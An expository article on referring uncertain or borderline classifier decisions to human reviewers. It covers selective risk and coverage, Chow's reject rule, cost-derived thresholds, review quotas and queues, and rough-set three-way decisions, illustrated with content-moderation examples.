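# Referring uncertain and borderline AI classifications to human reviewers

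## What it means for a classifier to refer a case to a person

A classifier is a system that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. It may sort skin lesions into benign and malignant, or posts on a social platform into permitted and forbidden. An ordinary classifier returns a class for every input, even when its answer is little better than chance. Its operators can instead have it refer some inputs, which means that the system abstains from making an automatic decision and a human reviewer decides. Researchers often say "defer" for the same act, and the older term is "reject". A post that is rejected in this sense has received no verdict from the classifier and may stay online. The inputs that a system refers make up its review region.

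Classifiers are faster and less expensive than human reviewers, but they are sometimes wrong. If their errors cluster among inputs that are identifiable in advance, people can correct many of them with a modest amount of work, though identifying those inputs is difficult.

### From scores to a decision

Suppose a platform receives 10,000 posts a day and forbids threats of violence. Its classifier turns each post into numbers and passes them through a function that developers have fitted to many earlier posts with known labels (the training data). The function produces one score for each class. A last step usually rescales the scores so that they add up to one and look like probabilities, such as 0.93 for "permitted" and 0.07 for "threat". The label is the class with the highest score. With two classes, the label changes when a score crosses 0.5, the decision threshold.

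A second rule determines whether the platform acts on that label. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) calls the first rule the predictor and the second the rejector. The combined system returns the predictor's label if the rejector accepts it and a special "no decision" symbol if not. Most rejectors use a confidence score, a number that ranks the system's decisions from most to least trustworthy. According to *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025), a common choice is the largest class probability, which is 0.93 in the example. The operator sets a minimum, and every post that does not exceed it goes to a reviewer. If the minimum is 0.7, the post at 0.93 keeps its automatic label and a post at 0.55 goes to a person. With two classes, this means the system permits posts whose probability of being a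 threat is below 0.3, removes those above 0.7 and refers the rest. The two cut-offs need not be symmetric around 0.5, because where they belong depends on how serious each kind of error is.

A rejector can also be separate from the predictor. Hendrickx and colleagues describe one that filters posts before they reach the predictor, holding back a post in a language absent from the training data, for example. Such a filter requires few resources, and an operator can add it to any existing system. But because it does not use the predictor's scores, it cannot identify posts that look familiar but that the predictor handles poorly. Developers can instead train a single model with "refer" as one of its outputs. This may perform better, because the predictor and rejector adjust to each other during training, but it may also require a new learning algorithm.

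### Coverage, selective risk and calibration

Suppose the platform's classifier would get 800 of 10,000 posts wrong if it decided them all. The platform instead refers the 2,000 posts with the lowest confidence scores to human reviewers, and 500 of the 800 errors are among them. The classifier decides the other 8,000 posts and gets 300 of them wrong.

Two quantities describe this arrangement. Coverage is the share of all inputs that the system decides by itself, here 80%. Selective risk is the error rate among those inputs: 300 out of 8,000, or 3.75%. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, give the general definitions. Let g(x) be 1 when the system accepts its own label for input x and 0 when it abstains. Then

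coverage = E[g(X)]

selective risk = E[loss · g(X)] / E[g(X)]

where E stands for the average over all inputs and the loss is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct label. In the example the numerator is 300/10,000, or 0.03, and dividing by 0.8 gives 0.0375.

The selective risk of 3.75% covers only the 8,000 posts the classifier decided itself. The error rate of the whole operation also depends on the reviewers, who also make mistakes on their 2,000 posts. No reviewer sees the 300 errors that remain among the 8,000. The improvement from 8% to 3.75% comes entirely from the ranking. If the platform had chosen the 2,000 posts at random, about 160 errors would have gone to reviewers, and the remaining 640 among 8,000 posts would still be an error rate of 8%.

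Coverage and selective risk have to be judged together because, as El-Yaniv and Wiener remark, a system can achieve zero risk by abstaining on everything. They therefore study the trade-off between the two. An operator can set a maximum selective risk and seek the greatest coverage within it, or set a minimum coverage and seek the lowest risk. A platform with enough staff to review 2,000 posts a day is in the second position. It can score a sample of labelled posts, find the value below which 20% of their confidence scores fall, and use that value as its minimum. The sample must be kept out of training because the classifier's scores on its training posts tend to overstate how well it performs.

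A classifier is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that cases given 80% turn out right 80% of the time. Referral by rank does not require calibration. If a classifier overstates all its confidence scores but keeps their order, the platform refers the same 2,000 posts and obtains the same selective risk. Overstated scores become a problem when someone sets the minimum at 0.95 and expects at most one error in twenty among the posts above it, because the actual error rate may be higher. A classifier that gave every post in the example a confidence of 0.92 would be perfectly calibrated, since it is right on 92% of them, but its scores would be useless for choosing which posts to refer.

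### Four sources of doubt

A classifier may be unreliable on a post because the classes overlap in the data. "See you after school" could be a plan between friends or a threat, and the words alone do not show which. Training on more posts of the same kind will not help, but more information about each post, such as the preceding conversation, might. Statisticians call this irreducible uncertainty aleatoric.

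Doubt can also come from a shortage of training data. If the developers had only a dozen examples of some regional slang, a different dozen might have produced a different classifier. This doubt is called epistemic because it reflects a lack of knowledge, and more data reduces it. In the extreme case, the input resembles nothing in the training data. Hendrickx and colleagues list several causes, including broken sensors, gradual change in the inputs, and examples designed to mislead the classifier.

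Surveys sort these cases into two types. Ambiguity rejection means abstaining where the classifier cannot recover the right relation between input and class, and novelty rejection means abstaining on inputs too different from the training examples. The surveys define ambiguity slightly differently. Hendrickx and colleagues include errors that arise because a model is too simple for its task, such as a straight line fitted to a curved boundary, whereas Ruggieri and Pugnana tie ambiguity to aleatoric uncertainty and treat a poor choice of model as a separate, epistemic problem. For referral, what matters is that they agree on where the inputs lie: ambiguous inputs are close to the boundary between classes, and novel inputs are far from the training data. An input far from both may well still receive a high confidence score. A rule that refers only low-scoring inputs won't refer it, so the system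 also needs to test whether inputs resemble the training data. Ruggieri and Pugnana cite a medical system that does this by withholding predictions for patients younger than any in its training data.

The last source of doubt is the written rule. Both kinds of rejection assume that the input has a correct class, or at least a definite probability of each class, and that the classifier has failed to find it. But a platform's rule may not specify whether a joke counts as a threat. Such a gap looks like overlap in the training data, since annotators will have labelled similar posts differently. The remedy is different, however, because somebody has to amend or interpret the rule before any amount of context can settle the case. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of content moderation, separates "evidence deficits", such as a missing transcript, from "policy gaps", such as an edge case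 that the guidelines do not cover.

One can measure how open a rule is to interpretation by giving the same case to several competent readers and comparing their judgments. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines a set of reasonable interpreters, records the share who reach each judgment, and computes the entropy of those shares, which is zero when all interpreters agree and greatest when they divide evenly. The result depends on who counts as reasonable. Written principles clearly leave room for disagreement. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) cites a finding that different executors of the same "constitution", a list of principles in ordinary language, agree only 73% of the time.

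### A case near the threshold and a case the rule leaves open

A classifier can be uncertain about a post that people would agree on. An invented example is "Spoil the ending and I'll kill you," which a classifier might score as a borderline threat but most readers would take as a joke.

Under a rule against threats of violence, a classifier may give a friendly post containing "I'll kill you" a 0.52 probability of being a violation, because the phrase appears in its training data in both real threats and banter. This is close to the decision threshold, yet five reviewers all permit the post within seconds. Suppose the platform then changes the rule to prohibit "violent language directed at other users" and retrains the classifier on labels that record only the majority view of several annotators. Most annotators marked such phrases as violations, so the probability rises to 0.97. But three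 of the five reviewers now consider the post a violation because its language is violent and addresses another user, while the other two think the rule concerns hostility and see none in the post. If the platform requires a minimum confidence of 0.7 for automatic decisions, it refers the post to a person under the first rule, when reviewers agree, and decides it automatically under the second, when they disagree.

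Singh and Pakrashi (2026) looked for this mismatch in images in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* They trained eight models on each of two image collections. The test images, each labelled by several people, were 10,000 small photographs of animals and vehicles in one collection and 3,572 faces labelled by emotion in the other. All eight models gave the same label while the human annotators disagreed on 50.4% of the photographs and 33.5% of the faces. The models disagreed while the annotators were unanimous on 2.6% of the photographs and 5.2% of the faces.

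The 50.4% figure is less serious than it sounds. Each photograph had about fifty annotators, so one careless click was enough to make it "divided", while the models cast only eight votes in total. Most of the models mislabelled only eight of the 5,044 photographs in question. If the aim of referral is to catch errors, very little was lost on these photographs. The loss was more serious with the faces, where there were 103 errors among 1,195 images.

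A less crude comparison in the same study also points this way. Singh and Pakrashi measured human disagreement on each image on a scale from 0 to 1. Keeping only the images on which the models' average confidence exceeded 0.95 lowered the mean disagreement from 0.075 to 0.057 for photographs and from 0.247 to 0.156 for faces. Even with this strict threshold, most of the human disagreement remained among the cases that a machine would decide.

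The connection is somewhat better established for social media posts. Anand, Mokhberian and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model*, trained classifiers on majority labels from three collections of posts that annotators had judged for offensiveness or hate. Confidence was lower where annotators disagreed more, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.45. They call the relation robust, which is true statistically, but agreement among annotators accounts for only about 14% to 20% of the variation in confidence. Nobody can compute their measure of confidence for a new, unlabeled post, because it is the average probability that a model gave to the majority label during training.

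Singh and Pakrashi consider the objection that misplaced confidence is harmless if the label is right, and reply that nobody yet knows whether the label is right when the classifier is in use. The objection still has some force for photographs of cats and trucks, because there is a fact about what each picture shows and the models nearly always identified it correctly. It has much less force where a written rule is open to interpretation, because the majority label is then only the more popular of two defensible readings. A platform that wants people to settle such cases needs a way to find them that doesn't rely on the classifier's confidence.

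### A short history

The idea is nearly as old as automatic classification. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, applied statistical decision theory to the machine reading of badly printed characters, seeking the lowest error rate for a given rejection rate. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, gave an optimum rule for rejection and a general relation between the two rates. In 1982 Zdzisław Pawlak reached a similar division without probabilities. His rough sets group objects that the available descriptions cannot tell apart, and separate what surely belongs to a class from what only possibly belongs, with a boundary region between. Chow had assumed that the underlying probabilities were known; El-Yaniv and Wiener, who introduced the term "selective classification" in 2010, asked what combinations of risk and coverage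 a learner can guarantee from a finite sample. None of this work took the reviewer's performance into account. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) did so in *Predict Responsibly*, with "learning to defer", on which a growing literature has appeared since 2018. In their example, a model is poor at detecting an unpigmented form of melanoma, but the doctor working with it is even worse, so the model should keep the case despite its doubt. They also proved that the older approach is the special case in which the reviewer's expected loss is the same on every input.

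## Choosing which cases to refer from the costs of error and review

A platform that refers every post with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 of being a threat needs a reason for choosing those cut-offs. Its managers can calculate both if they can assign costs to a wrongful removal, a missed threat and a review. For a post with a given probability, they choose the available action with the lowest average cost.

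### Three actions and their expected losses

The platform can remove a post, refer it or leave it online. *Three-way Investment Decisions with Decision-theoretic Rough Sets* (Liu, Yao and Li, 2011) labels such actions P (positive), B (boundary) and N (negative), after the three regions of rough-set theory. A post either violates the rule or does not, so the three actions have six possible losses. Each loss is written as λ with two letters, the first for the action and the second for whether the post violates the rule.

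| Action | Post violates the rule | Post is legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Remove (P) | λPP, a correct removal | λPN, a wrongful removal |
| Refer (B) | λBP, a review of a violating post | λBN, a review of a legitimate post |
| Clear (N) | λNP, a missed violation | λNN, a correct clearance |

The two losses for referral include the reviewer's time and, if reviewers make mistakes, the average cost of those mistakes. Let p be the probability that the post violates the rule. The expected losses are then

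remove: λPP · p + λPN · (1 − p)

refer: λBP · p + λBN · (1 − p)

clear: λNP · p + λNN · (1 − p)

Removing the post costs no more than referring it when

(λPN − λBN)(1 − p) ≤ (λBP − λPP) p

The left side is the amount a review saves on a legitimate post, multiplied by the chance that the post is legitimate. The right side is the amount a review wastes on a post that the platform could have removed at once, multiplied by the chance that it is such a post. Solving for p gives the upper threshold:

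α = (λPN − λBN) / ((λPN − λBN) + (λBP − λPP))

Comparing referral with clearance in the same way gives the lower one:

β = (λBN − λNN) / ((λBN − λNN) + (λNP − λBP))

The platform removes posts at or above α, clears those at or below β and refers the rest. The derivation needs the losses to come in a sensible order. For a violating post, removal must cost no more than review, and review less than clearance; for a legitimate post the order is reversed. Even then there may be nothing to refer, because β can exceed α. A review region exists only if

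(λBP − λPP)(λBN − λNN) < (λPN − λBN)(λNP − λBP)

The platform should therefore refer posts only if reviewing those an automatic decision would get right adds little loss compared with the loss that review prevents on those it would get wrong. Otherwise, the platform should use a single threshold, at the probability where removing and clearing a post have the same expected loss.

Liu and colleagues apply the scheme to oil exploration, where the middle action is to study a field further before drilling. They assign illustrative revenues and costs to eight types of field, and the resulting thresholds differ widely. With a 45% chance of oil, a company would drill in one type of field (α = 0.40), study another (β = 0.38, α = 0.46) and abandon a third (β = 0.62).

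### A worked example

Suppose that removing a legitimate post costs 10, leaving a violating one online costs 20, a review costs 1 and correct decisions cost nothing. Reviewers make no mistakes. Then

α = (10 − 1) / ((10 − 1) + (1 − 0)) = 0.90

β = (1 − 0) / ((1 − 0) + (20 − 1)) = 0.05

and the platform refers every post between 0.05 and 0.90. It is easy to check the two ends. Clearing a post at 0.05 has an expected loss of 0.05 × 20 = 1, and removing a post at 0.90 has an expected loss of 0.10 × 10 = 1, which is the price of a review in both cases.

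When reviewers are perfect and correct decisions cost nothing, a review cost of c gives an upper threshold of α = 1 − c/10 and a lower threshold of β = c/20. Each threshold then depends on the cost of only one kind of error. With c = 1, raising the cost of a missed violation from 20 to 40 lowers β from 0.05 to 0.025 and leaves α unchanged. This may still give reviewers many more posts to check, since most posts on most platforms are harmless and have low scores.

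At a review cost of 4, the region shrinks to between 0.20 and 0.60. At about 6.7 it disappears, with both thresholds at one third. Deciding automatically has its highest expected loss at this probability, about 6.7 whether the platform removes or clears the post, so a review that costs more than this is not worthwhile for any post.

Reviewer error also narrows the region. If reviewers get 10% of posts wrong and a review costs 1, referring a violating post costs 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 3 on average and referring a legitimate one costs 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2. The thresholds become 2/19 and 8/11, or about 0.11 and 0.73. Posts at 0.08 or 0.80, which would be worth referring to a perfect reviewer, are now better left to the classifier. The calculation assumes that reviewers are equally likely to err on every post, an assumption that learning to defer doesn't require.

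### Chow's rule

If both kinds of error cost 1, a review costs c and reviewers are perfect, the thresholds are α = 1 − c and β = c. The platform refers a post when the larger of its two class probabilities is below 1 − c. Chow published this rule in 1970. *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (Hellman and Raviv, 1970) states it as a threshold on the top probability, set by the relative costs of error and rejection. The rule works for any number of classes because the expected loss of an automatic decision is always 1 minus the top probability. If a review costs a tenth as much as an error, the platform refers every post with a top probability below 0.9. With two classes, the top probability is never below 0.5, so the platform refers nothing if a review costs at least half as much as an error.

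*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) adds fallible reviewers to the rule. In this analysis, software reads the fields of a document, and each field has a probability q of being correct. An error costs L, a review costs c, and a reviewed field is still wrong with probability r. Review is the cheaper choice when

q < 1 − r − c/L

Suppose a review costs 1 and leaves 2% of fields wrong. If misreading an account number costs 100, the number should go to a reviewer when confidence is below 0.97. A comment field whose misreading costs 2 should go to a reviewer only when confidence is below 0.48. A single confidence threshold for the whole document would therefore be wrong for at least one of the two fields.

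Whether an error is a miss or a false alarm can matter as much as the field it occurs in. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, study a classifier that predicts whether the Columbia River will be warm enough on a given day to harm salmon. They set the cost of a missed warm day at 100, a false alarm at 3 and a review at 1. These costs lead to two limits for review, where Chow's rule has one. With a perfect reviewer, a day classified as safe needs review if the chance of error exceeds 0.01, while a day classified as dangerous needs review only if that chance exceeds 0.333.

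### Three ways to state the aim

All of these rules require the costs of reviews and errors to be expressed in the same units. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, point out that this is difficult when the two have different physical units. A hospital may know how many scans its radiologists can read in a day but not how many hours of their time preventing one missed tumour is worth. It can instead set a target for coverage or for selective risk, the two aims that El-Yaniv and Wiener study.

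Franc and colleagues proved that the same kind of rule is optimal for these two aims and for the aim of lowest total cost. The rule uses r(x), the expected loss of the best automatic decision on input x, which is 1 minus the top probability when all errors have equal cost. An optimal system decides automatically where r(x) is below a threshold and refers the case where r(x) is above it. Franc and Prusa had already proved this for the cost and risk aims in *On Discriminative Learning of Prediction Uncertainty*.

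If a system decides a post with a 30% chance of error and refers another with a 10% chance, swapping the two lowers the selective risk without changing the coverage. A system with no such swaps left to make decides the inputs with the lowest r(x) and refers the rest. The three aims differ only in how they set the cutoff between the two groups.

The threshold equals the review cost if one is stated, but under a coverage target it depends on how many inputs lie at each level of risk, and ties may have to be broken at random. If a platform can review 2,000 posts, and 1,500 have a risk above 0.3 while another 1,000 have a risk of exactly 0.3, it should refer the 1,500 and 500 of the others, chosen at random. A target for selective risk limits the average risk among automatic decisions. A platform that accepts 4% errors among these decisions need not refer every post with a risk above 4%, because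 it can meet the target by deciding equal numbers of posts at 1% and 7%.

The three aims also lead to different results when the inputs change. Suppose coded language that is hard for a platform's classifier to label suddenly becomes common, but the classifier's probabilities remain accurate.

| What the operator fixes | What happens when posts become harder |
|---|---|
| Cost of a review | The threshold stays the same and reviewers receive more posts |
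| Coverage | Reviewers receive the same number of posts and the classifier makes more errors |
| Selective risk | The classifier's error rate stays the same and coverage falls |

An operator who fixes the coverage still has to consider costs. *MOBA* (2019) notes that such models require the costs of the different errors, or at least their ratio. In the worked example, a post at 0.25 has an expected loss of 5 if the platform clears it, and a post at 0.60 has an expected loss of 4 if the platform removes it. The post at 0.25 should therefore go to a reviewer first, although a ranking by top probability would put the post at 0.60 ahead of it.

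### Estimated probabilities and disputed costs

Chow's proof assumes that the class probabilities are exactly known. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) examines what happens when the probabilities are estimated. If a classifier overstates its probabilities for one class and understates them for another, a single threshold accepts too many doubtful cases of the first class and refers too many clear cases of the second. No single threshold can fix both problems, so the paper proposes a separate threshold for each class.

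They tested class-specific thresholds on 10,944 pixels from aerial and radar images of English farmland, which two classifiers sorted into five types of ground cover. At every referral rate up to 20%, these thresholds gave higher accuracy than Chow's rule, which uses one threshold for all classes. But they set the thresholds on the same test pixels they used to measure accuracy. On the data used to set them, five thresholds can always do at least as well as one, since all five can take the same value. The experiment therefore shows that better thresholds existed for these pixels, but not whether an operator could have found them in advance.

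Yu and colleagues used separate test data, and their results are less encouraging for elaborate methods. They trained a model to estimate the chance of an error from several signals, including the classifier's confidence, disagreement among its component models and distance from the training data. On 1,208 test days, it gave a randomly chosen error a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct decision 88.9% of the time, compared with 86.9% for confidence alone. But the learned model referred 44% of days at an average cost of 0.567 a day, while Chow's rule referred 31% at a cost of 0.416. A fully automatic system with a cost-sensitive threshold would have cost 0.596.

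Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to the threshold of 0.01 for days that the classifier calls safe. They had 1,195 days to learn the risk of error from, and the classifier was wrong on about 98 of them. With so few examples, it is hard to tell a risk of 0.5% from one of 2%, and a rule with such a low threshold depends on that distinction. The learned model did better on six of the twelve classifiers they tried, so Chow's rule is not better in general. But the result shows that a better ranking is not enough when the rule compares a probability with a fixed number.

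The operator may also never discover that the estimates are wrong. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) study systems that learn the true label only when an expert reviews the case. If such a system overestimates its accuracy at some level of confidence, it stops referring cases at that level and receives no further evidence about them. Their algorithm deliberately underestimates the classifier's accuracy, so it refers more cases at the beginning. The estimate rises towards the observed rate as reviews accumulate.

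More data will not determine what costs to assign to errors and reviews. Yu and colleagues call their ratio of 100 to 3 to 1 illustrative, and also try values from 1 to 500 for a missed warm day. With a value of 500, a day classified as safe needs review if its risk of error exceeds 0.002, while with a value of 1 it never does. On a social platform, a wrongful removal harms the author, a missed threat harms its target, and the company pays for reviews. How to weigh these is a policy decision, and the company has an obvious interest in the outcome.

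An operator who doesn't know exactly what a review costs may still know whether it costs less than a certain amount. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction* (2026) derives a break-even cost per review, below which referral is cheaper than using the best single threshold. For a given review region, this is the loss from errors that referral prevents, divided by the number of cases referred. If perfect reviewers see 2,000 posts and prevent 500 errors that would have cost 15 each, the break-even cost is 3.75 per review.

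### When the number of reviews is fixed

Under the cost rule, the thresholds determine how many cases are reviewed, but a platform with staff for 2,000 reviews a day has to select cases to fit that quota. Yu and colleagues prove that the best use of k reviews is to refer the k cases with the largest expected saving, stopping early if a review would cost more than it saves. Because the most valuable reviews come first, each additional review saves less than the one before.

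A quota on reviews has the same effect as a higher review cost. Suppose that reviews cost 1 in the worked example but the staff can handle only the posts between 0.20 and 0.60. The platform then behaves as if a review cost 4. One more review would save it the difference of 3, which managers can compare with the cost of hiring. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) uses this correspondence to train classifiers under a quota. Its algorithm tries a review cost, checks how many cases the resulting system refers, and adjusts the cost by repeatedly halving the search range until the number fits the quota.

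Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, search for the two thresholds directly. They simulated 10,000 items with scores clustered near 0 and near 1, in one balanced version and two with more items at one end. For each version, they paired 30 values of the lower threshold with 30 of the upper and ran every pair 100 times. They assumed that reviewers are always right and that the scores are true probabilities. Their main measure was F1, which is the number of true positives divided by the sum of that number and half the number of errors (false positives and false negatives).

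On the balanced scores, reviewing 20% of items gave an F1 of about 0.93. The shape of the two clusters implies an F1 of about 0.88 without review. The gains diminished as more items were reviewed. Muric and Minton also report that the version with most scores near 0 needed far more review than the one with most scores near 1. This difference arises because F1 does not count correctly cleared items. Muric and Minton attribute it to lower confidence, but the weights they give make the two versions mirror images, so the classifier is equally confident in both.

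They then applied the method to a working system that matches records referring to the same entity, and estimated an F1 above 0.985 with fewer than 3% of pairs under review. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because they had no true labels for these pairs and calculated F1 by treating the system's own scores as correct probabilities. An overconfident system would have produced an equally high F1.

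Muric and Minton's formal objective, to maximize the expected number of true positives within the review budget, is also flawed. An item above the lower threshold adds the same amount to this total whether a reviewer confirms it or the system accepts it automatically, so the upper threshold has no effect. The best policy under this objective is to accept every item as positive and review none. Their F1 results do not depend on this objective, and they mention an alternative, the total number of correct decisions, which is maximized by reviewing the items with scores closest to 0.5. For F1, the most valuable items to review are around a lower score, because the best single cut-off for F1 is never above 0.5.

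A daily quota is simple to apply if all the posts are available at once. In practice they arrive one at a time, and a referral made in the morning may delay a more urgent one in the afternoon. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (2024) therefore replaces the fixed cost of a review with a model in which posts wait for reviewers and the delay causes a loss. Saketos and colleagues work out the best rule for a similar queue. It has the same form as Chow's, except that the cost of a review includes the additional waiting it will cause, so the threshold depends on the length of the queue and the time remaining.

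Their formula for clearing a queue indicates the size of this effect. If a waiting post costs 0.1 per minute and a single reviewer has an even chance of finishing a case in any minute, a post that joins an empty queue adds 0.2 to the cost of waiting, and one that joins 19 others adds 4. If the review itself costs 1, the platform in the worked example should refer posts between 0.06 and 0.88 when the queue is empty, but only those between 0.25 and 0.50 when 19 are waiting. Even these ranges are too wide if more posts are on their way, because each referral makes those posts wait longer too.

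Saketos and colleagues tested their algorithm on 50,000 queries drawn from medical exam questions, with experts who were always right. Accounting for the queue made no difference when the experts could finish each case before the next arrived. When they were slower, an otherwise similar algorithm that ignored the queue had much higher costs.

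## Rough sets and three-way decisions

Cost-based referral requires a probability for each post. Rough sets start instead with a table of past cases and divide it into three parts, according to whether the recorded facts are enough to show that a case belongs to a class, enough to show that it does not, or not enough to decide. Researchers later matched these parts to the actions of accepting, rejecting and deferring. The thresholds between the parts are the α and β derived in the previous section.

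### Cases with the same description

Suppose a platform has a table of 80 posts that people have labelled. The table describes each post only by whether it contains no violent phrase, one, or several. Two posts with one violent phrase each are indiscernible. They may differ in other ways, but the table doesn't record those differences, so any rule based on it has to treat the two posts alike.

Let [x] be the group of all posts with the same description as post x, and let X be the set of posts that violate the rule. Fujita and Smarandache (2026), in *Handbook of Rough Set Extensions and Uncertainty Models*, give the standard definitions:

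lower approximation of X = every x whose group [x] lies entirely inside X

upper approximation of X = every x whose group [x] contains at least one member of X

boundary region = the upper approximation without the lower approximation

Based on the table alone, posts in the lower approximation certainly violate the rule, because every post with the same description does, and posts outside the upper approximation certainly comply. The boundary contains the groups of posts that share a description but include both violating and compliant posts.

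The handbook's example has six patients, described only by fever and cough. Two have a high fever and a cough, but one of them has influenza and the other a cold. Two have a high fever without a cough, and both have influenza. The last two have neither symptom and are healthy. The lower approximation of influenza therefore contains the two patients with fever alone. The upper approximation adds the two who also cough. These two form the boundary because no rule that uses only fever and cough can separate them.

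The platform's 80 posts fall into three groups.

| Violent phrases | Posts | Violating | Share | Classical region | Action with α = 0.90 and β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several | 20 | 19 | 0.95 | Boundary | Remove, with 1 error |
| One | 10 | 7 | 0.70 | Boundary | Refer |
| None | 50 | 2 | 0.04 | Boundary | Clear, with 2 errors |

Every group is mixed, so the lower approximation is empty and the upper approximation contains all 80 posts. Classical rough sets therefore put every post in the boundary, even though one group is almost entirely violating and another almost entirely legitimate.

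The two thresholds come from the earlier worked example, in which a wrongful removal costs 10, a missed violation 20 and a review by a perfect reviewer 1. The platform refers only the 10 posts in the middle group. It makes three errors on the other 70, removing one legitimate post and leaving two violating posts online. These errors cost 50 and the ten reviews cost 10, so the total is 60. Reviewing all 80 posts would cost 80. Deciding every post automatically would also cost 80, because the platform would then remove the whole middle group, including its three legitimate posts.

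As Liu and colleagues note, Pawlak's original model is the special case with α = 1 and β = 0. The threshold formulas give these values when a review costs no more than a correct automatic decision. The classical boundary is thus the right review region when reviews are free and reviewers never make mistakes.

The boundary region also tends to grow as the platform adds posts. If the attributes stay the same, a mixed group stays mixed, but a single exception moves a pure group into the boundary. One mislabelled post can do this to a group of a thousand, so a platform with a large, slightly noisy table may be able to classify almost no posts with certainty.

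### Descriptions that are too fine

Recording more about each post can shrink the boundary, and sometimes this is a real improvement. For example, knowing whether the author and recipient are friends might separate banter from threats among the ten posts with one violent phrase.

But the boundary also shrinks when the new attribute is unrelated to the rule. Suppose the platform adds the time of posting, recorded to the second, and no two posts share a time. Each post then forms its own group. The 28 violating posts make up the lower approximation, the 52 legitimate ones lie outside the upper approximation, and the boundary is empty. A classifier that looks up descriptions in this table makes no errors on these posts, but it cannot classify the next one because no earlier post has the same description.

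A milder version of the problem is harder to notice. The platform might divide the ten posts with one violent phrase into those with an even number of characters and those with an odd number. By chance, all five even posts might violate the rule, but only two of the five odd ones. The platform would then automatically remove any post with one violent phrase and an even number of characters, and expect no errors. If whether the number is even or odd is irrelevant and the true violation rate is 70% for both groups, three in ten of these removals will be wrongful.

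Violation rates estimated from small groups are unreliable even before anyone splits the groups. If 2 of 50 posts are violations, a 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 0.5% to 14%, which includes the 5% threshold. If 19 of 20 are violations, the interval runs from about 75% to nearly 100%, which includes the 90% threshold. The platform therefore has to check its regions on posts that it kept out of the table.

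Rough-set researchers often simplify a table by looking for a reduct, a minimal set of attributes that still separates every pair of objects that the full set separates. This doesn't help here, because the time of posting is a reduct by itself. Fujita and Smarandache also list models that require descriptions to be similar rather than identical, so that a new post can be compared with its nearest neighbours. These models can handle a post unlike any in the table, but someone has to decide how near a neighbour must be.

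### From approximations to decisions

Once α is below 1, the positive region no longer contains only certain members, and in the example it includes a legitimate post. Yiyu Yao, a computer scientist at the University of Regina, therefore interpreted the regions as decisions. In *Papers on three-way decisions and decision-theoretic rough sets (DTRS)*, Yao assigns the positive region to acceptance, the negative region to rejection, and the boundary to "abstaining or a deferred decision". The two thresholds represent how much incorrect acceptance and incorrect rejection the operator will tolerate.

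*A Theory of Three-way Decisions*, another of Yao's pages, defines three-way decision-making much more broadly, as dividing any whole into three parts and choosing a strategy for each. Rough sets are only one way to make the division. The theory is too general to determine which cases an operator should refer, which requires a particular model with particular thresholds.

Witold Pedrycz introduced one such model, shadowed sets, in 1998 for fuzzy sets, in which an object belongs to a category to some degree between 0 and 1. A post might be hostile to degree 0.6, which describes how well the vague word "hostile" fits the post, not the probability that it is hostile. Pedrycz's method raises high degrees to 1, lowers low degrees to 0 and leaves a "shadow" of unresolved objects in between. It sets the cut-offs so that the total amount of raising and lowering matches the size of the shadow. The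 calculation does not consider how serious different errors would be, so the method is better suited to summarising a vague concept than to allocating reviewers.

Operators often cannot state their losses, and game-theoretic rough sets address this difficulty. Liu and colleagues describe an approach by Herbert and Yao that treats measures of performance as players in a game, each of which enlarges or shrinks the regions to improve its own value. If the players are accuracy and coverage, for example, a wider boundary improves accuracy and a narrower one improves coverage, and the outcome of the game sets the thresholds. The operator no longer has to assign a loss to a missed threat. But the choice of players and their possible moves still determines how much errors matter, and an outsider may find that choice harder to question than a stated loss.

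### What differs from Chow's rule

For two classes and known losses, the model uses the same rule as the literature on the reject option, under a different name. According to Liu and colleagues, the model reduces to "variable precision" rough sets when α = 1 − β. Chow's thresholds for two classes, 1 − c and c, have this form.

They also use "reject" in different senses. Chow's classifier rejects a post by giving no decision, whereas Yao's model rejects a post by deciding that it does not belong to the class, and the platform leaves it online. Even researchers in Yao's group have used both senses. In a 2010 paper on spam, Zhou, Yao and Luo described the third option in their three-way filter as "rejection", meaning a refusal to decide.

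The two approaches differ more substantially in where the probabilities come from. Chow's rule takes them as given, while a rough set estimates them from groups of cases with identical descriptions. This estimate is crude, and Liu and colleagues offer it only as an illustration that better methods could replace. Its advantage over a neural network's score is that it comes with a specific group of cases that reviewers can examine. If 7 of 10 posts with the same description violate a content rule, either the description omits something relevant or the labels are inconsistent, and someone can read the ten posts to find out which and correct the problem.

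The third option also tends to serve different purposes in these literatures. Chow's machine passes a badly printed character to a person or leaves it unread. In three-way decision theory, deferral often means gathering more information and trying again.

### Buying information before referring a case

In a sequential three-way decision, the system gets more information about each boundary case and decides again. Only the cases still in the boundary at the end go to a person. A spam filter might classify a message by its header and examine the body only if the header is inconclusive.

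Gathering extra information is worthwhile if the loss from obtaining it plus the expected loss of the decision made with it is lower than the expected loss of the best decision available now. Derner (2026) proves this condition in *CATWAY* for a robot that can ask one clarifying question, and the same reasoning applies to a platform.

Suppose the platform can retrieve the conversation before each of the ten posts with one violent phrase, at a cost of 0.2 per post. Six posts belong to running quarrels, and all six violate the rule. The other four are exchanges between friends, and one of them violates it. The platform removes the six automatically and refers the four, because their share of violations, 0.25, lies between the thresholds. The total cost is 6 (2 for the conversations and 4 for the reviews), compared with 10 for referring all ten posts. If each conversation cost more than 0.6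 to retrieve, the platform should skip this step. The saving also depends on the same pattern holding for future posts, and ten posts are weak evidence that it will.

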